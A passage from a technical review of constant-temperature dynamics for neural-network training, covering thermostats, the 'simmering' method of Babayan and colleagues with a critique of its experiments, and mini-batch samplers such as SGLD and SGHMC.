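with $N$ in place of $N+1$ in front of the logarithm. Since $H_{\text{NP}}$ is zero at the start and stays zero, the factor $s$ does nothing except convert Nosé's time into physical time. *Constant-temperature molecular-dynamics algorithms for mixed hard-core/continuous potentials* notes that the exact trajectories of this Nosé–Poincaré system are identical to those of the Nosé–Hoover equations, and that only the Nosé–Poincaré form permits a symplectic integrator. Carl Dettmann had found a similar Hamiltonian in 1996, also fixed at zero, according to *From Hard Spheres and Cubes to Nonequilibrium Maps* (2020). Because the exact trajectories are the same, the Hamiltonian form does nothing to cure the ergodicity problem.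 Its advantage is the long-run stability of the numerical solution.

### Thermostats that use random forces

Every thermostat so far is deterministic, so the same start always gives the same trajectory, apart from rounding errors. Langevin dynamics instead uses a constant friction $\gamma > 0$ and adds a random force to each momentum:

$$dp_i = -\frac{\partial U}{\partial w_i}\,dt - \gamma\,p_i\,dt + \sqrt{2\gamma m_iT}\;dB_i,$$

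where $dB_i$ is an independent Gaussian random number with variance $dt$. The strength of the noise follows from a balance. Friction reduces the average of $p_i^2$ at $2\gamma$ times its current value per unit of time, while the noise adds $2\gamma m_iT$. The two cancel when the average is $m_iT$, the canonical value. With weaker noise the weights would settle at too low a temperature, and with stronger noise at too high a one.

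The Langevin thermostat's random force acts on every weight separately, so it pushes identical oscillators out of their plane and an isolated oscillator off its torus. Q-Chem's documentation recommends this thermostat over the program's single Nosé–Hoover chain for particularly stiff systems. However, it requires a new random number for every weight at every step, and $E_{\text{ext}}$ can no longer be used to check the code. Strong friction also slows exploration.

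Hans Andersen's 1980 thermostat uses no friction term and instead replaces a particle's momentum at random times with a draw from the Gaussian with variance $m_iT$. Between these replacements, the particles follow plain Verlet dynamics. HMC refreshes momentum in the same way, but for all the weights at once. If the refreshes are too frequent, the weights change direction before they have moved far, and the smooth motion that made the dynamics attractive becomes a random walk.

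## The case for training at a fixed temperature with full-data gradients

Babayan and colleagues replace ordinary training with the Nosé–Hoover chain. Their method, simmering, runs the chain at a small but nonzero temperature on the training loss as coded, with no prior over the weights. They call the wider approach "sufficient training" because each network only has to be good enough.

### The lowest training loss is not the truth

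The argument starts from noise in the data. In the simplest of the experiments, Babayan and colleagues take 101 equally spaced inputs between −1 and 1 and generate the outputs as

$$y = \sin(2\pi x) + 0.1\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. They train on 65 of the points. Since the noise has variance 0.01, the true sine curve has an expected sum of squared errors of 65 × 0.01 = 0.65 on the training data. The network has two hidden layers of 20 units and 481 weights, counting biases, so an efficient optimiser can push the sum well below 0.65. To get there it has to fit some of the noise.

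Babayan and colleagues conclude that optimisation is "doomed to fail (in terms of generalizability) any time it works". They point out that the usual remedies for overfitting, such as early stopping and dropout, all keep training away from the minimum, and that each relies on assumptions about the data that may not hold in a new problem. They would rather not aim for the minimum at all than add a technique to keep training from reaching it.

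The premise is sound for a flexible network and noisy data, but a loss of about 0.65 is not enough to identify a good network. A network that passes exactly through 64 of the points and misses the last by 0.8 has almost the same loss as the true curve. To address this, simmering samples many networks, each with a probability that depends only on its loss, and averages them.

### The free energy and the entropic force

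The mathematical starting point is the integral

$$Z(\beta) = \int e^{-\beta L(w)}\,d^Nw, \qquad \beta = 1/T,$$

which Babayan and colleagues call the Pareto-Laplace transform of the training loss $L$. It is the normalising constant of the canonical distribution under another name. They describe it as a generating function for sufficiently trained networks because its derivatives give the statistics of the loss. The average loss at temperature $T$ is $-d\ln Z/d\beta$, and the second derivative of $\ln Z$ is the variance.

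The "Laplace" in the name becomes clear if we group the weight settings by loss. Let $\Omega(L)\,dL$ be the volume of weight space in which the loss lies between $L$ and $L + dL$. Then

$$Z(\beta) = \int_0^\infty \Omega(L)\,e^{-\beta L}\,dL,$$

which is the Laplace transform of $\Omega$. Define the entropy as $S(L) = \ln\Omega(L)$. The integrand becomes

$$\Omega(L)\,e^{-L/T} = e^{-F/T}, \qquad F = L - TS.$$

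The most probable loss minimises the free energy $F$ and satisfies $T\,dS/dL = 1$. Below that point, as the loss rises, the number of weight settings grows faster than the probability of each one falls. This produces an average push away from the minimum of the loss, called the entropic force. The program doesn't compute this force explicitly. It applies only the gradient of the loss and the thermostat's friction, and the weights drift to higher losses because many more settings have those losses, just as a gas fills a jar because many more arrangements of its molecules are spread out.

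The last layer of the sine network gives an idea of the force's strength. The squared error is exactly quadratic in this layer's 21 weights when the other weights are fixed, so each of the 21 directions adds $T/2$ to the loss on average in the canonical distribution. At the experiment's temperature of 0.05, this puts the loss 0.525 above the lowest the last layer could reach, and the hidden layers add more. The temperature is thus high enough to raise the training loss to roughly the true curve's 0.65 or higher. One can check this only by knowing the noise, as the experimenters did here because they generated it.

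All of this follows by ordinary calculus if $Z$ is finite, but for these networks $Z$ is infinite. The output of a tanh unit stays between −1 and 1 however large its incoming weights become, so the loss stays bounded over an infinite volume of weight space and the integral diverges. In the networks with other activation functions, weights can also grow without limit while the loss stays bounded. A penalty on large weights would fix this, but the losses in the experiments include none. A short run that begins at sensible weights can still produce useful networks, but it has no canonical distribution to converge to, and in a long enough run the weights would wander outwards indefinitely.

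### Averaging over loosely constrained directions

The free energy explains why the weights leave the minimum, but not why their average prediction should be better. To explain that, Babayan and colleagues use information geometry, which measures the distance between two weight settings by how much their predictions differ. The Fisher information matrix gives this distance for small changes in the weights. Its large eigenvalues correspond to "stiff" directions, in which a small step changes the predictions a lot, and its small eigenvalues to "sloppy" directions, in which even a long step changes them little. Networks with many more weights than the data can determine have many sloppy directions.

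On this account, simmering moves the weights mainly along the sloppy directions. This is easy to verify near a quadratic minimum, where the canonical distribution has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T/\lambda}$ in a direction of curvature $\lambda$. At $T = 0.05$ this is 0.011 for a curvature of 400 and 2.2 for a curvature of 0.01, so the weights travel 200 times as far in the sloppy direction. Raising the temperature increases these standard deviations, so a near-optimal setting of the weights is fewer standard deviations from the optimum. This is one way to understand the claim that $T$ shortens distances in weight space. Babayan and colleagues argue that averaging the sampled networks removes the effect of the sloppy directions, and with it the effect of having too many weights. They regard simmering as a form of model reduction, with the temperature controlling how much it simplifies.

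That last step is heuristic and can fail. For example, the least-squares polynomial with 65 coefficients passes through all 65 noisy sine points and swings wildly between them. Its predictions are linear in the coefficients, so the squared error is quadratic, and the canonical distribution is a Gaussian centred on the least-squares coefficients at every temperature. The average of the sampled curves is therefore the original overfit curve, and raising the temperature only widens the spread around it. The heat also doesn't go mainly into the sloppy directions, because each direction adds the same $T/2$ to the squared error and so disturbs the predictions on the training data by the same amount.

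Any improvement in the average must therefore come from how a network's loss surface differs from a symmetric bowl. Smooth functions may occupy more of the weight space than jagged ones with the same loss, so a sampler would find them more often. This is plausible for particular networks, but only experiments can settle it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study the link between entropy and generalisation separately in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*. Babayan and colleagues describe the superiority of sufficient training as a generic feature of their whole family of methods, but the polynomial is a counterexample to such a general claim.

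### Retrofitting and starting from scratch

There are two ways to use simmering. "Retrofitting" starts from a network that Adam, a widely used optimiser, has already overfitted. The program takes over Adam's final weights and estimates each weight's velocity from the last two updates,

$$v_i \approx \frac{w_{i,t} - w_{i,t-1}}{h},$$

so the simulation begins where the optimiser stopped and with the motion it had. The thermostat starts at $T = 0$. The temperature then rises in equal steps to a target that the user chooses, and the program collects networks once it is there. In the other version, which Babayan and colleagues call "ab initio", the weights start from a standard random initialisation and the temperature stays constant throughout.

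In both versions the step size $h$ replaces the learning rate, and the weights and thermostat variables all have mass 1. Babayan and colleagues use the full-batch gradient at each step for simplicity, but this also prevents mini-batch noise from adding an unknown amount of heat. They also say that other thermostats could work, so the case for sufficient training does not depend on the thermostat chain.

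Setting all the masses to 1 is easier to justify for the first thermostat variable than for the later ones in the chain. The first variable's frequency $\omega$ is about $\sqrt{2NT/Q}$, which is highest in a car-mileage experiment with 4,673 weights at $T = 0.5$. There $h\omega$ is about 0.14, well below the stability limit of 2. For the later variables, a mass of 1 gives a natural timescale of $1/\sqrt T$, which is 32 units of time in the experiment on handwritten digits and 100 in the one on particle collisions. The complete runs last only 12 and 30 units, so the later variables have little time to do what Martyna, Klein and Tuckerman added them for.

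### Six repaired networks and two trained from scratch

The test problems are small. Besides the noisy sine, Babayan and colleagues use Auto-MPG (the fuel economy of cars), Iris (three species of flower, classified here by sepal width and petal width), Higgs (simulated particle collisions with and without a Higgs boson) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The MNIST network is LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, with its activation functions changed to ReLU.

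| Problem and start | Hidden layers | Training / test examples | Loss | $T$ | $h$ | Steps run; networks kept | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sine, from Adam | 20, 20 (tanh) | 65 / 36 | summed squared error | 0.05 | 0.002 | 10,000; last 3,000 | mean |
| Auto-MPG, horsepower only, from Adam | 64, 64 (ReLU) | 313 / 79 | summed squared error | 0.4 | 0.001 | 12,000; last 6,000 | mean |
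| Auto-MPG, six features, from Adam | 64, 64 (tanh) | 315 / 77 | mean squared error | 0.5 | 0.002 | 10,000; last 6,000 | mean |
| Iris, from Adam | 100, 50, 50 (tanh) | 112 / 38 | cross-entropy | 0.1 | 0.002 | 10,000; a tenth of the last 7,000 | majority vote |
| Higgs, from Adam | 512 × 4 (ELU) | 10,000 / 1,000 | cross-entropy | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 15,000; last 12,000 | majority vote |
| MNIST, from Adam | LeNet-5 (ReLU) | 10,000 / 1,000 | cross-entropy | 0.001 | 0.002 | 6,000; last 4,000 | majority vote |
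| Auto-MPG, horsepower only, random start | 10 (tanh) | 300 / 92 | mean squared error | 1 | 0.002 | 40,000; last 39,000 | mean |
| Iris, 36 random starts | 100, 50, 50 (tanh) | 112 / 38 | cross-entropy | 0.002 | 0.001 | 25,000 per start; 2,000 of the last 10,000 | majority vote |

The retrofitting runs raise the temperature in steps, one every 200 to 1,000 iterations. For Higgs and MNIST, the step is as large as the target temperature, so the temperature rises in a single jump rather than gradually.

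In the charts, retrofitting beats the overfit Adam network on the test data in all six cases. Accuracy rises on MNIST, Higgs and Iris, and the error of the fit falls on the sine and on both versions of Auto-MPG. The difference is clearest on the sine, where Adam's curve visibly departs from the true one and the average of the simmered networks almost coincides with it. Babayan and colleagues report the sizes of the gains only in the charts. For the networks trained from scratch, they show smooth boundaries between the Iris species and an Auto-MPG curve that does not fit individual noisy points. They use the share of votes and the spread of the curves as estimates of uncertainty.

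The temperatures do not follow an obvious rule. The two Iris experiments use the same data split, network and loss, but the temperature is 0.1 after Adam and 0.002 from random starts, which is 50 times lower. The two horsepower experiments use temperatures of 0.4 and 1, but the first sums its loss over the examples and the second averages it. Averaging over 300 examples has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by 300, so the second run is about 750 times as hot as the first on a common scale. The second run's much smaller network may be part of the reason. The listed settings include only a training set and a test set for each problem. If the experimenters picked temperatures using test results, the comparison with Adam favours simmering.

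### Adam as the only opponent

Adam ran with its default settings and a constant learning rate of 0.002 for 200 to 3,500 passes through the data. This deliberately produced overfit networks, so the experiments are good evidence that simmering can repair an overfit network on small problems. They are much weaker evidence for the abstract's claim that it outperforms "leading optimization-based approaches", because anyone who cared about test accuracy would have stopped Adam earlier.

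The obvious alternative is early stopping, which means monitoring the error on held-out data and stopping when overfitting begins. *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998) explains the method and compares 14 automatic criteria for when to stop. Early stopping reduces the compute needed for training, and the loss curves in the sine experiment show the test error diverging from the training error while Adam is still running. The preprint discusses early stopping, bagging, boosting and dropout, but its experiments include none of them, nor do they include weight decay or deep ensembles.

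Deep ensembles are the most important comparison because simmering needs so much computation. With full-batch gradients, retrofitting the MNIST network takes 6,000 passes through the data, on top of the 300 that Adam needed to train it. With the same 6,000 passes, one could train 20 more networks with Adam from different random starts and average the predictions of all 21. Prediction also takes a lot of computation, because the simmered ensemble has to run each new digit through 4,000 members, although neighbouring members are nearly identical. Even a weight that moved at the typical thermal speed and never reversed direction would travel only about 0.25 while the program collected all 4,000.

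The Iris experiment with 36 random starts also doesn't isolate the effect of temperature. Its votes come from 72,000 networks, which differ both because of thermal noise in the weights and because they started in different places. The different starts could account for much of the smoothness of the boundaries. A vote among 36 networks trained by Adam would have been easy to run and would have helped separate the two effects.

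It would also help to separate the effect of reaching a "good enough" training loss from the effect of averaging networks. Flooding aims for a good enough loss without averaging. It follows the gradient downhill when the average training loss is above a chosen threshold and uphill when it is below. If flooding to the same training loss did as well as simmering, the thermostat and the ensemble would be unnecessary. If a single simmered network did no better than one trained with Adam, and only the average improved, the gain would come from averaging. Babayan and colleagues allow for this second possibility when they say that the individual networks need not be more accurate on test data.

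The preprint does not test a mini-batch sampler either, so its experiments cannot establish whether a deterministic chain with exact gradients beats stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or the thermostat of Ding and colleagues on the same network. HMC with its accept-or-reject test would also have been practical on problems with 65 or 112 training examples, and a comparison with it would have shown whether the finite step size and the short runs distort the results.

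The small test sets also add some uncertainty. Misclassifying one more Iris flower lowers accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With 1,000 test images and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 0.7 points, though comparing two methods on the same images can be more precise. Repeating each experiment with several random splits would take little compute for the smaller datasets.

The work has since appeared in *Nature Communications* as *Sufficient is better than optimal for training neural networks*. The journal's figure on retrofitting, which Queen's University reproduces, uses the same datasets and comparison with Adam as the preprint. In Queen's University's *Research team unveils advancement in neural networks* (2025), van Anders says that a diverse collection of networks substantially outperforms both an individual network and a non-diverse collection. The preprint's experiments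 are relevant to the comparison with an individual network, but they don't compare diverse and non-diverse collections.

Van Anders also says the method is "tailor made" for settings where data are scarce, such as diagnosing rare diseases or detecting fraud. This seems the right place to look for an advantage, because overfitting is worst when data are few, and full-batch gradients then take little compute. Early stopping also requires held-out examples, which are hard to spare when data are scarce, although choosing simmering's temperature might require them just as much.

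### How far "minimally biased" goes

Babayan and colleagues claim that simmering makes minimally biased assumptions about the errors in the training data and therefore gives a minimally biased estimate of the uncertainty in its predictions. The basis is the principle of maximum entropy. Among all probability densities over the weights with a given average loss, the canonical density $P$ has the largest entropy, $-\int P\ln P\,dw$. If $q$ is any other density with the same average loss, the difference in entropy is

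$$\int q\,\ln\frac{q}{P}\,dw \;\ge\; 0.$$

So $P$ is the least committal choice for someone who knows the average loss and nothing else, provided that $Z$ is finite.

However, the theorem takes the loss as given, and most of the assumptions about errors are in the loss. Squared error assumes Gaussian noise of the same width at every input. That is correct for the sine data, because Babayan and colleagues generated them that way. It would be wrong for measurements with occasional gross errors, and a thermostat would then sample the wrong distribution, however accurate the sampling.

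Entropy also depends on how the weights are parameterized. If we write a weight as $w = u^3$ and the program moves $u$ instead, the network can compute exactly the same functions as before, each with the same loss. But a flat density in $u$ is proportional to $|w|^{-2/3}$ in $w$, which favours small weights, so the maximum-entropy ensemble changes, and so do its predictions. An ensemble that is neutral about the weights is therefore not necessarily neutral about the predictions, which are what the user wants to know about.

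Finally, the temperature sets the width of the uncertainty estimate. Near a quadratic minimum, quadrupling $T$ doubles the spread of the weights in every direction and roughly doubles the spread of the predictions. In the sine experiment, using $T = 0.2$ instead of 0.05 would make the uncertainty band about twice as wide for the same 65 points. The maximum-entropy argument gives the form of the distribution for a chosen average loss, but it does not determine what that average should be.

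## The case for mini-batch sampling: stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Simmering's full-batch gradients are manageable for 65 points on a sine curve, but supporters of mini-batch sampling argue that they take too much computation for large datasets. In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Welling and Teh (2011) fitted a logistic regression, which is a network with no hidden layers, to about 26,000 records in mini-batches of 10. Its accuracy on new data levelled off in less than one pass through the records. A full pass contained about 2,600 updates, whereas a full-batch sampler would have made only one.

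Mini-batch noise can also be useful, because a sampler needs randomness anyway. Langevin dynamics deliberately gives every momentum random pushes, and mini-batch noise also pushes the momenta at random. If the user knows how strong this noise is, or can keep it weak, it can supply part of the heat that the chosen temperature requires.

### HMC and its accept-or-reject test

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the full-batch method that the mini-batch samplers modify. At $T = 1$, one iteration goes as follows:

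1. Draw a fresh momentum for every weight from the Gaussian with variance $m_i$.
2. Run a chosen number of leapfrog steps from $(w, p)$, ending at a proposal $(w^*, p^*)$.
3. Accept the proposal with probability $\min\big(1,\, e^{H(w,p) - H(w^*,p^*)}\big)$.
4. After a rejection, return to the old weights and count them again as the next sample.

Exact Hamiltonian motion would conserve $H$, so HMC would accept every proposal, but leapfrog steps make a small energy error. The Metropolis test accepts a rise in $H$ of 0.1 about 90% of the time and a rise of 3 about 5% of the time.

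The test removes the error of the finite step size completely. Because leapfrog steps are reversible and preserve volume, each move from a state $a$ to a state $b$ has a matching move in the opposite direction. In the canonical distribution, the rate of moves from $a$ to $b$ is proportional to

$$e^{-H(a)}\min\big(1,\,e^{H(a)-H(b)}\big) = \min\big(e^{-H(a)},\,e^{-H(b)}\big).$$

The right-hand side is symmetric in $a$ and $b$, so moves in the two directions balance and leave the canonical distribution unchanged.

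$H$ contains $U$, a sum over every training example. Suppose a proposal changes the losses on individual examples by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.01. An estimate of the total change from 128 of 50,000 examples has a standard error of about $50{,}000 \times 0.01/\sqrt{128} = 44$, but the acceptance test depends on energy differences of around 1. HMC therefore needs the whole dataset for the test as well as for every leapfrog step.

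### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), Welling and Teh's method, does without the test and the momentum. With $M$ training examples and a mini-batch of $b$, the estimated gradient is

$$\nabla\tilde U(w) = -\nabla\log P(w) - \frac{M}{b}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}}\nabla\log P(y_i \mid x_i, w),$$

and the update is

$$w_{n+1} = w_n - h\,\nabla\tilde U(w_n) + \sqrt{2hT}\;\xi_n,$$

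where $\xi_n$ is a fresh standard Gaussian number for each weight. (Welling and Teh write $\epsilon$ for $2h$ and set $T = 1$.) With exact gradients, this is what a leapfrog step of size $\sqrt{2h}$ does to the weights if their momenta are fresh. SGLD thus resembles HMC with one-step trajectories and no test.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the mini-batch noise in one weight's gradient. At step size $h$ and temperature $T$, each update contains injected noise with variance $2hT$ and mini-batch noise with variance $h^2\sigma^2$. Dividing $h$ by 10 divides the injected variance by 10 and the mini-batch variance by 100, so the injected noise dominates when $h$ is small enough. The error from the finite step size also vanishes as $h$ approaches zero, which removes the need for an accept-or-reject test.

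Welling and Teh therefore shrink the step size during the run, subject to

$$\sum_n h_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n h_n^2 < \infty.$$

The step sizes in stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) must have an infinite sum, which lets the weights travel any distance, and a finite sum of squares, which keeps the accumulated mini-batch noise finite. SGLD behaves like ordinary stochastic gradient descent while the steps are large, then becomes a sampler as they shrink, without any change to the formula. In a test with two parameters, 100 data points and mini-batches of one, it reproduced a posterior with two peaks very accurately after 10,000 passes through the data, or a million updates.

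Shrinking steps also slow the sampler down, because successive weight settings become more and more alike. In practice, according to Leimkuhler and Shang (2015), in *Adaptive Thermostats for Noisy Gradient Systems*, users often prefer a fixed step, which leaves a permanent bias. The total noise variance is $2h(T + h\sigma^2/2)$, so SGLD samples at a temperature of about $T + h\sigma^2/2$. In a quadratic direction of curvature $\lambda$, the exact long-run variance is

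$$\frac{T + h\sigma^2/2}{\lambda\,(1 - h\lambda/2)}.$$

This formula also shows why Welling and Teh say their method is "not a silver bullet". When a statistical model describes its data correctly, the variance of the individual examples' gradients equals the average curvature each contributes, which gives $\sigma^2 \approx \lambda M/b$. At $T = 1$, keeping the excess variance from mini-batch noise to 1% requires $h = 0.02/\sigma^2$. SGLD then takes about $1/(h\lambda) = 50M/b$ steps, or 50 passes through the data, to lose most of its dependence on its starting point in that direction. Full-batch Langevin dynamics with a 1% error from its finite step has $h = 0.02/\lambda$ and takes 50 steps, again 50 passes. On this calculation, mini-batches save no computation once accurate sampling begins. Their advantage comes earlier, when the noise matters less and they reach the region of good weights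 quickly. Neural networks may not satisfy this equality between variance and curvature, so the balance may differ for them.

### Why mini-batch noise heats Hamiltonian motion

SGLD carries no momentum from one step to the next, so its weights follow a random walk. Keeping the momentum should help, but Chen, Fox and Guestrin showed in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2014) that simply putting mini-batch gradients into HMC's leapfrog steps fails. With unit masses and step size $h$, gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $h^2\sigma^2$ to the variance of each momentum at every step, or $h\sigma^2$ per unit of time, and nothing in the dynamics removes it. The average energy therefore rises by $h\sigma^2/2$ per weight per unit of time. Chen and colleagues proved that the entropy of the distribution keeps increasing, so the distribution drifts away from the canonical one and towards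 a uniform spread.

They simulated a single weight with $U = w^2/2$, $h = 0.1$ and a noise variance of 4. The formula predicts an energy gain of about 300 over their 15,000 steps, compared with a canonical average of 1 at $T = 1$, and the simulated trajectory does diverge. Drawing fresh momenta every 50 steps stopped the divergence but still gave the wrong distribution. The accept-or-reject test corrected the distribution, but it uses all the data. Frequent tests therefore take a lot of computation, while after a long noisy trajectory the energy has usually changed so much that the test rejects the proposal.

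The remedy in stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) is friction. With unit masses, the update is

$$
\begin{aligned}
w &\leftarrow w + h\,p,\\
p &\leftarrow p - h\,\nabla\tilde U(w) - h\gamma\,p + \mathcal N\big(0,\; 2(\gamma T - \hat B)\,h\big),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mathcal N(0, v)$ is a Gaussian random number with variance $v$. The number $\hat B$ is the user's estimate of $B = h\sigma^2/2$, which measures how much of the required noise the mini-batches already supply. If $\hat B = B$, the two sources of noise add up to $2\gamma Th$, exactly the amount that Langevin dynamics needs to balance its friction. The friction must be strong enough that $\gamma T$ is at least $\hat B$, since the program cannot inject a negative amount of noise.

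For many weights, $\sigma^2$ becomes a covariance matrix $V$ and $B = hV/2$. With a million weights, $V$ has a trillion entries, so for large models Chen and colleagues keep only the diagonal. The simplest choice is $\hat B = 0$, which relies on $B$ shrinking with the step size. Leimkuhler and Shang say that the true covariance is very hard to accommodate in practice and that a poor estimate can badly distort the sampling unless the step is small. Ding and colleagues instead use a thermostat that adjusts the friction during the run.

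### The temperature that a mini-batch sampler actually reaches

What does SGHMC sample if the user sets $\hat B = 0$? Leimkuhler, Matthews and Vlaar (2019), in *Partitioned integrators for thermodynamic parameterization of neural networks*, model mini-batch error as a Gaussian random force and point out an odd consequence: the step size appears in the continuous-time equation itself, because the force's strength is proportional to $\sqrt h$. The same model gives the sampler's effective temperature. Assume unit masses and a noise variance $\sigma^2$ that is the same for every weight and at every point. In each step, as in plain Langevin dynamics, friction removes $2h\gamma\langle p^2\rangle$ from the average of $p^2$ and the injected noise adds $2h\gamma T$, to first order in $h$. The mini-batch noise adds another $h^2\sigma^2$. In the long run the gains and losses cancel, and $\langle p^2\rangle$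 equals the effective temperature. Therefore

$$2h\gamma\,T_{\text{eff}} = 2h\gamma\,T + h^2\sigma^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T_{\text{eff}} = T + \frac{h\sigma^2}{2\gamma}.$$

Under these assumptions, mini-batch noise has the same effect as stronger injected noise. The weights have an effective temperature $T_{\text{eff}}$ and a density proportional to $e^{-U/T_{\text{eff}}}$, apart from other errors due to the finite step size.

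With $h = 0.01$, $\sigma = 10$, $\gamma = 1$ and $T = 1$, the extra term is $0.01 \times 100/2 = 0.5$, so the sampler runs at $T_{\text{eff}} = 1.5$. Near a quadratic minimum, the weights spread 22% too widely, and the typical $U$ is 50% further above the minimum than it should be.

Any of three changes brings $T_{\text{eff}}$ down to 1.05. Reducing the step to 0.001 requires ten times as many gradients for the same simulated time. Making the mini-batch ten times as large requires ten times as much computation per gradient. Raising the friction to 10 requires no extra gradients, but the weights keep their direction for only about 10 steps instead of 100. As the friction grows, SGHMC approaches SGLD, which moves in a random walk.

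More data makes the heating worse because $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $M^2/b$. Doubling the dataset size $M$ with the same batch size $b$ quadruples $\sigma^2$. Chen and colleagues recommend mini-batches of a few hundred examples and a learning rate inversely proportional to the size of the dataset.

Real mini-batch noise also differs between weights and changes as the weights move. If one weight has $\sigma = 1$ and another has $\sigma = 10$, the formula gives them temperatures of 1.005 and 1.5. The resulting distribution is not canonical at any temperature, so the user can't correct it by choosing a lower $T$.

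### The resemblance to ordinary training

Write $v = hp$ for the distance a weight moves in one step, $\eta = h^2$ and $\alpha = h\gamma$. At $T = 1$ the momentum update becomes

$$v \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,v - \eta\,\nabla\tilde U(w) + \mathcal N\big(0,\; 2(\alpha - \hat\beta)\,\eta\big), \qquad \hat\beta = h\hat B.$$

Without the final noise term, this is stochastic gradient descent with momentum, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $1-\alpha$ is the momentum coefficient. SGHMC therefore adds only one line to a standard training program, and Chen and colleagues suggest using settings from ordinary training.

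The correspondence also works in the other direction. Ordinary training with momentum injects no noise, but the noise from its mini-batches still heats the weights to a temperature of about $\eta\sigma^2/(2\alpha)$. In the worked example, where the learning rate is 0.0001 and the momentum coefficient is 0.99, this temperature is 0.5.

Two of the paper's formulas are worth checking before implementing them. The printed HMC algorithm reverses the sign of the energy difference, which would favour proposals with higher energy. For the special case of friction equal to $V$, the supplement gives a temperature of $1 + h$, but the balance above gives $1 + h/2$.

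Chen and colleagues tested the samplers on MNIST with a network of 100 hidden units, using 50,000 training digits in mini-batches of 500. SGHMC reached a low test error much sooner than SGLD, and both ended with lower error than gradient descent with or without momentum. On a million film ratings, the root-mean-square prediction error was 0.854 for both versions of gradient descent and 0.841 for both samplers, so sampling helped there but momentum made no difference. The samplers also averaged over the strength of the penalty on large parameters, while each version of gradient descent used a single value, which may explain some of the gain.

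### Betancourt's objection

Betancourt (2015) argues in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling* that adding friction removes what makes HMC worth using. HMC can handle complicated, high-dimensional distributions because its trajectories travel far in a consistent direction, and reducing the step size controls the error in those trajectories. Mini-batches introduce an error that a smaller step size does not remove.

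The error is clearest when a trajectory uses the same mini-batch throughout. The integrator then accurately follows the wrong potential energy. Betancourt's example estimates a mean from 500 measurements, each with a standard deviation of 2. The posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of about 0.09, but the estimate from a batch of 10 typically differs from the full-data value by 0.63. The trajectory therefore circles a point that is typically seven posterior standard deviations from the right one. A batch of 250 reduces the typical difference to about one posterior standard deviation, but only halves the computation.

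Drawing a new mini-batch at every leapfrog step lets some of the gradient errors cancel. But a trajectory of finite length still follows the average of the gradients it used, which differs from the full gradient. Betancourt shows that the errors cancel properly if the trajectory goes through all the batches in order and then back in reverse. That procedure uses all the data, so it amounts to a complicated full-batch integrator.

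Betancourt also measured how the error grows with dimension, using the acceptance rate that the full-data test would give. Full-batch HMC kept a high rate as the dimension increased, while the rate for the subsampled versions collapsed. The experiment was rather unfavorable to subsampling because it used only the first five of 25 batches, ignoring four fifths of the data. Betancourt accepts that subsampling can work for "tall" data, which have many redundant examples for each parameter, but sees little hope for "wide" data, which are sparse relative to the complexity of the model. Networks with more weights than training examples are more like wide data.

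Chen, Ding and Carin (2015), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient MCMC Algorithms with High-Order Integrators*, reply that nobody needs an accurate trajectory. A user averages predictions over many weight settings, so it's enough for those averages to converge. They prove that with unbiased gradients and an integrator of order $K$, the bias after $L$ steps is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{Lh} + h^K.$$

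A long enough run with small enough steps therefore comes as close to the right average as the user wants. This shows that subsampling doesn't have to fail, but it doesn't resolve the objection about speed.

The theorem also overstates how quickly the error shrinks with the step size for $K = 2$. It implies that halving a fixed step would quarter the remaining error, regardless of mini-batch noise. But the excess temperature $h\sigma^2/(2\gamma)$ is proportional to $h$ for any integrator, so halving the step only halves the excess.

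Whether mini-batches save computation depends on the size of the gradient noise. Suppose that $\gamma = T = 1$ and the user tolerates an excess temperature of 5%, so that $h = 0.1/\sigma^2$. One unit of simulated time then takes 1,000 mini-batch gradients for $\sigma = 10$ and 100,000 for $\sigma = 100$. A full-batch run with $h = 0.01$ takes 100 gradients on 50,000 examples, which is as much computation as about 39,000 gradients on mini-batches of 128. Mini-batches therefore take far less computation than full batches when $\sigma = 10$, but more when $\sigma = 100$.

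*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling* (2017) accepts that naive subsampling compromises the features that make HMC scale well, and proposes two subsampled versions of HMC designed to avoid this problem.

### A recipe for every continuous sampler

Each sampler so far came with its own argument for why it preserves the canonical distribution. Ma, Chen and Fox (2015), in *A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, replaced these with a single one. Let $z$ contain the weights and any auxiliary variables, and let $H(z)$ be their total energy. At $T = 1$, the recipe is

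$$dz = \big[-(D + Q)\,\nabla H + \Gamma\big]\,dt + \sqrt{2D}\;dW, \qquad \Gamma_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\big(D_{ij} + Q_{ij}\big),$$

where $dW$ is a vector of independent Gaussian random numbers with variance $dt$. The matrix $D$ sets the strength of the noise and must be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. The matrix $Q$ must be skew-symmetric, meaning that $Q_{ij} = -Q_{ji}$. With $Q$ constant and no noise, $z$ moves along a surface of constant $H$, as in Hamiltonian motion.

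Under these dynamics, a probability density $\rho(z)$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot\big[(D + Q)(\rho\,\nabla H + \nabla\rho)\big].$$

For $\rho \propto e^{-H}$, the gradient $\nabla\rho$ equals $-\rho\nabla H$, so the last bracket is zero and the density stays constant. Any permitted $D$ and $Q$ will do. Ma and colleagues also proved the converse: under mild conditions, every continuous Markov process with this stationary distribution fits the recipe for some $D$ and $Q$. For unit masses and $N$ weights, the familiar samplers correspond to these choices:

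| Sampler | Variables | $D$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, between momentum draws | $w, p$ | 0 | $\begin{pmatrix}0 & -I\\ I & 0\end{pmatrix}$ |
| SGLD | $w$ | $I$ | 0 |
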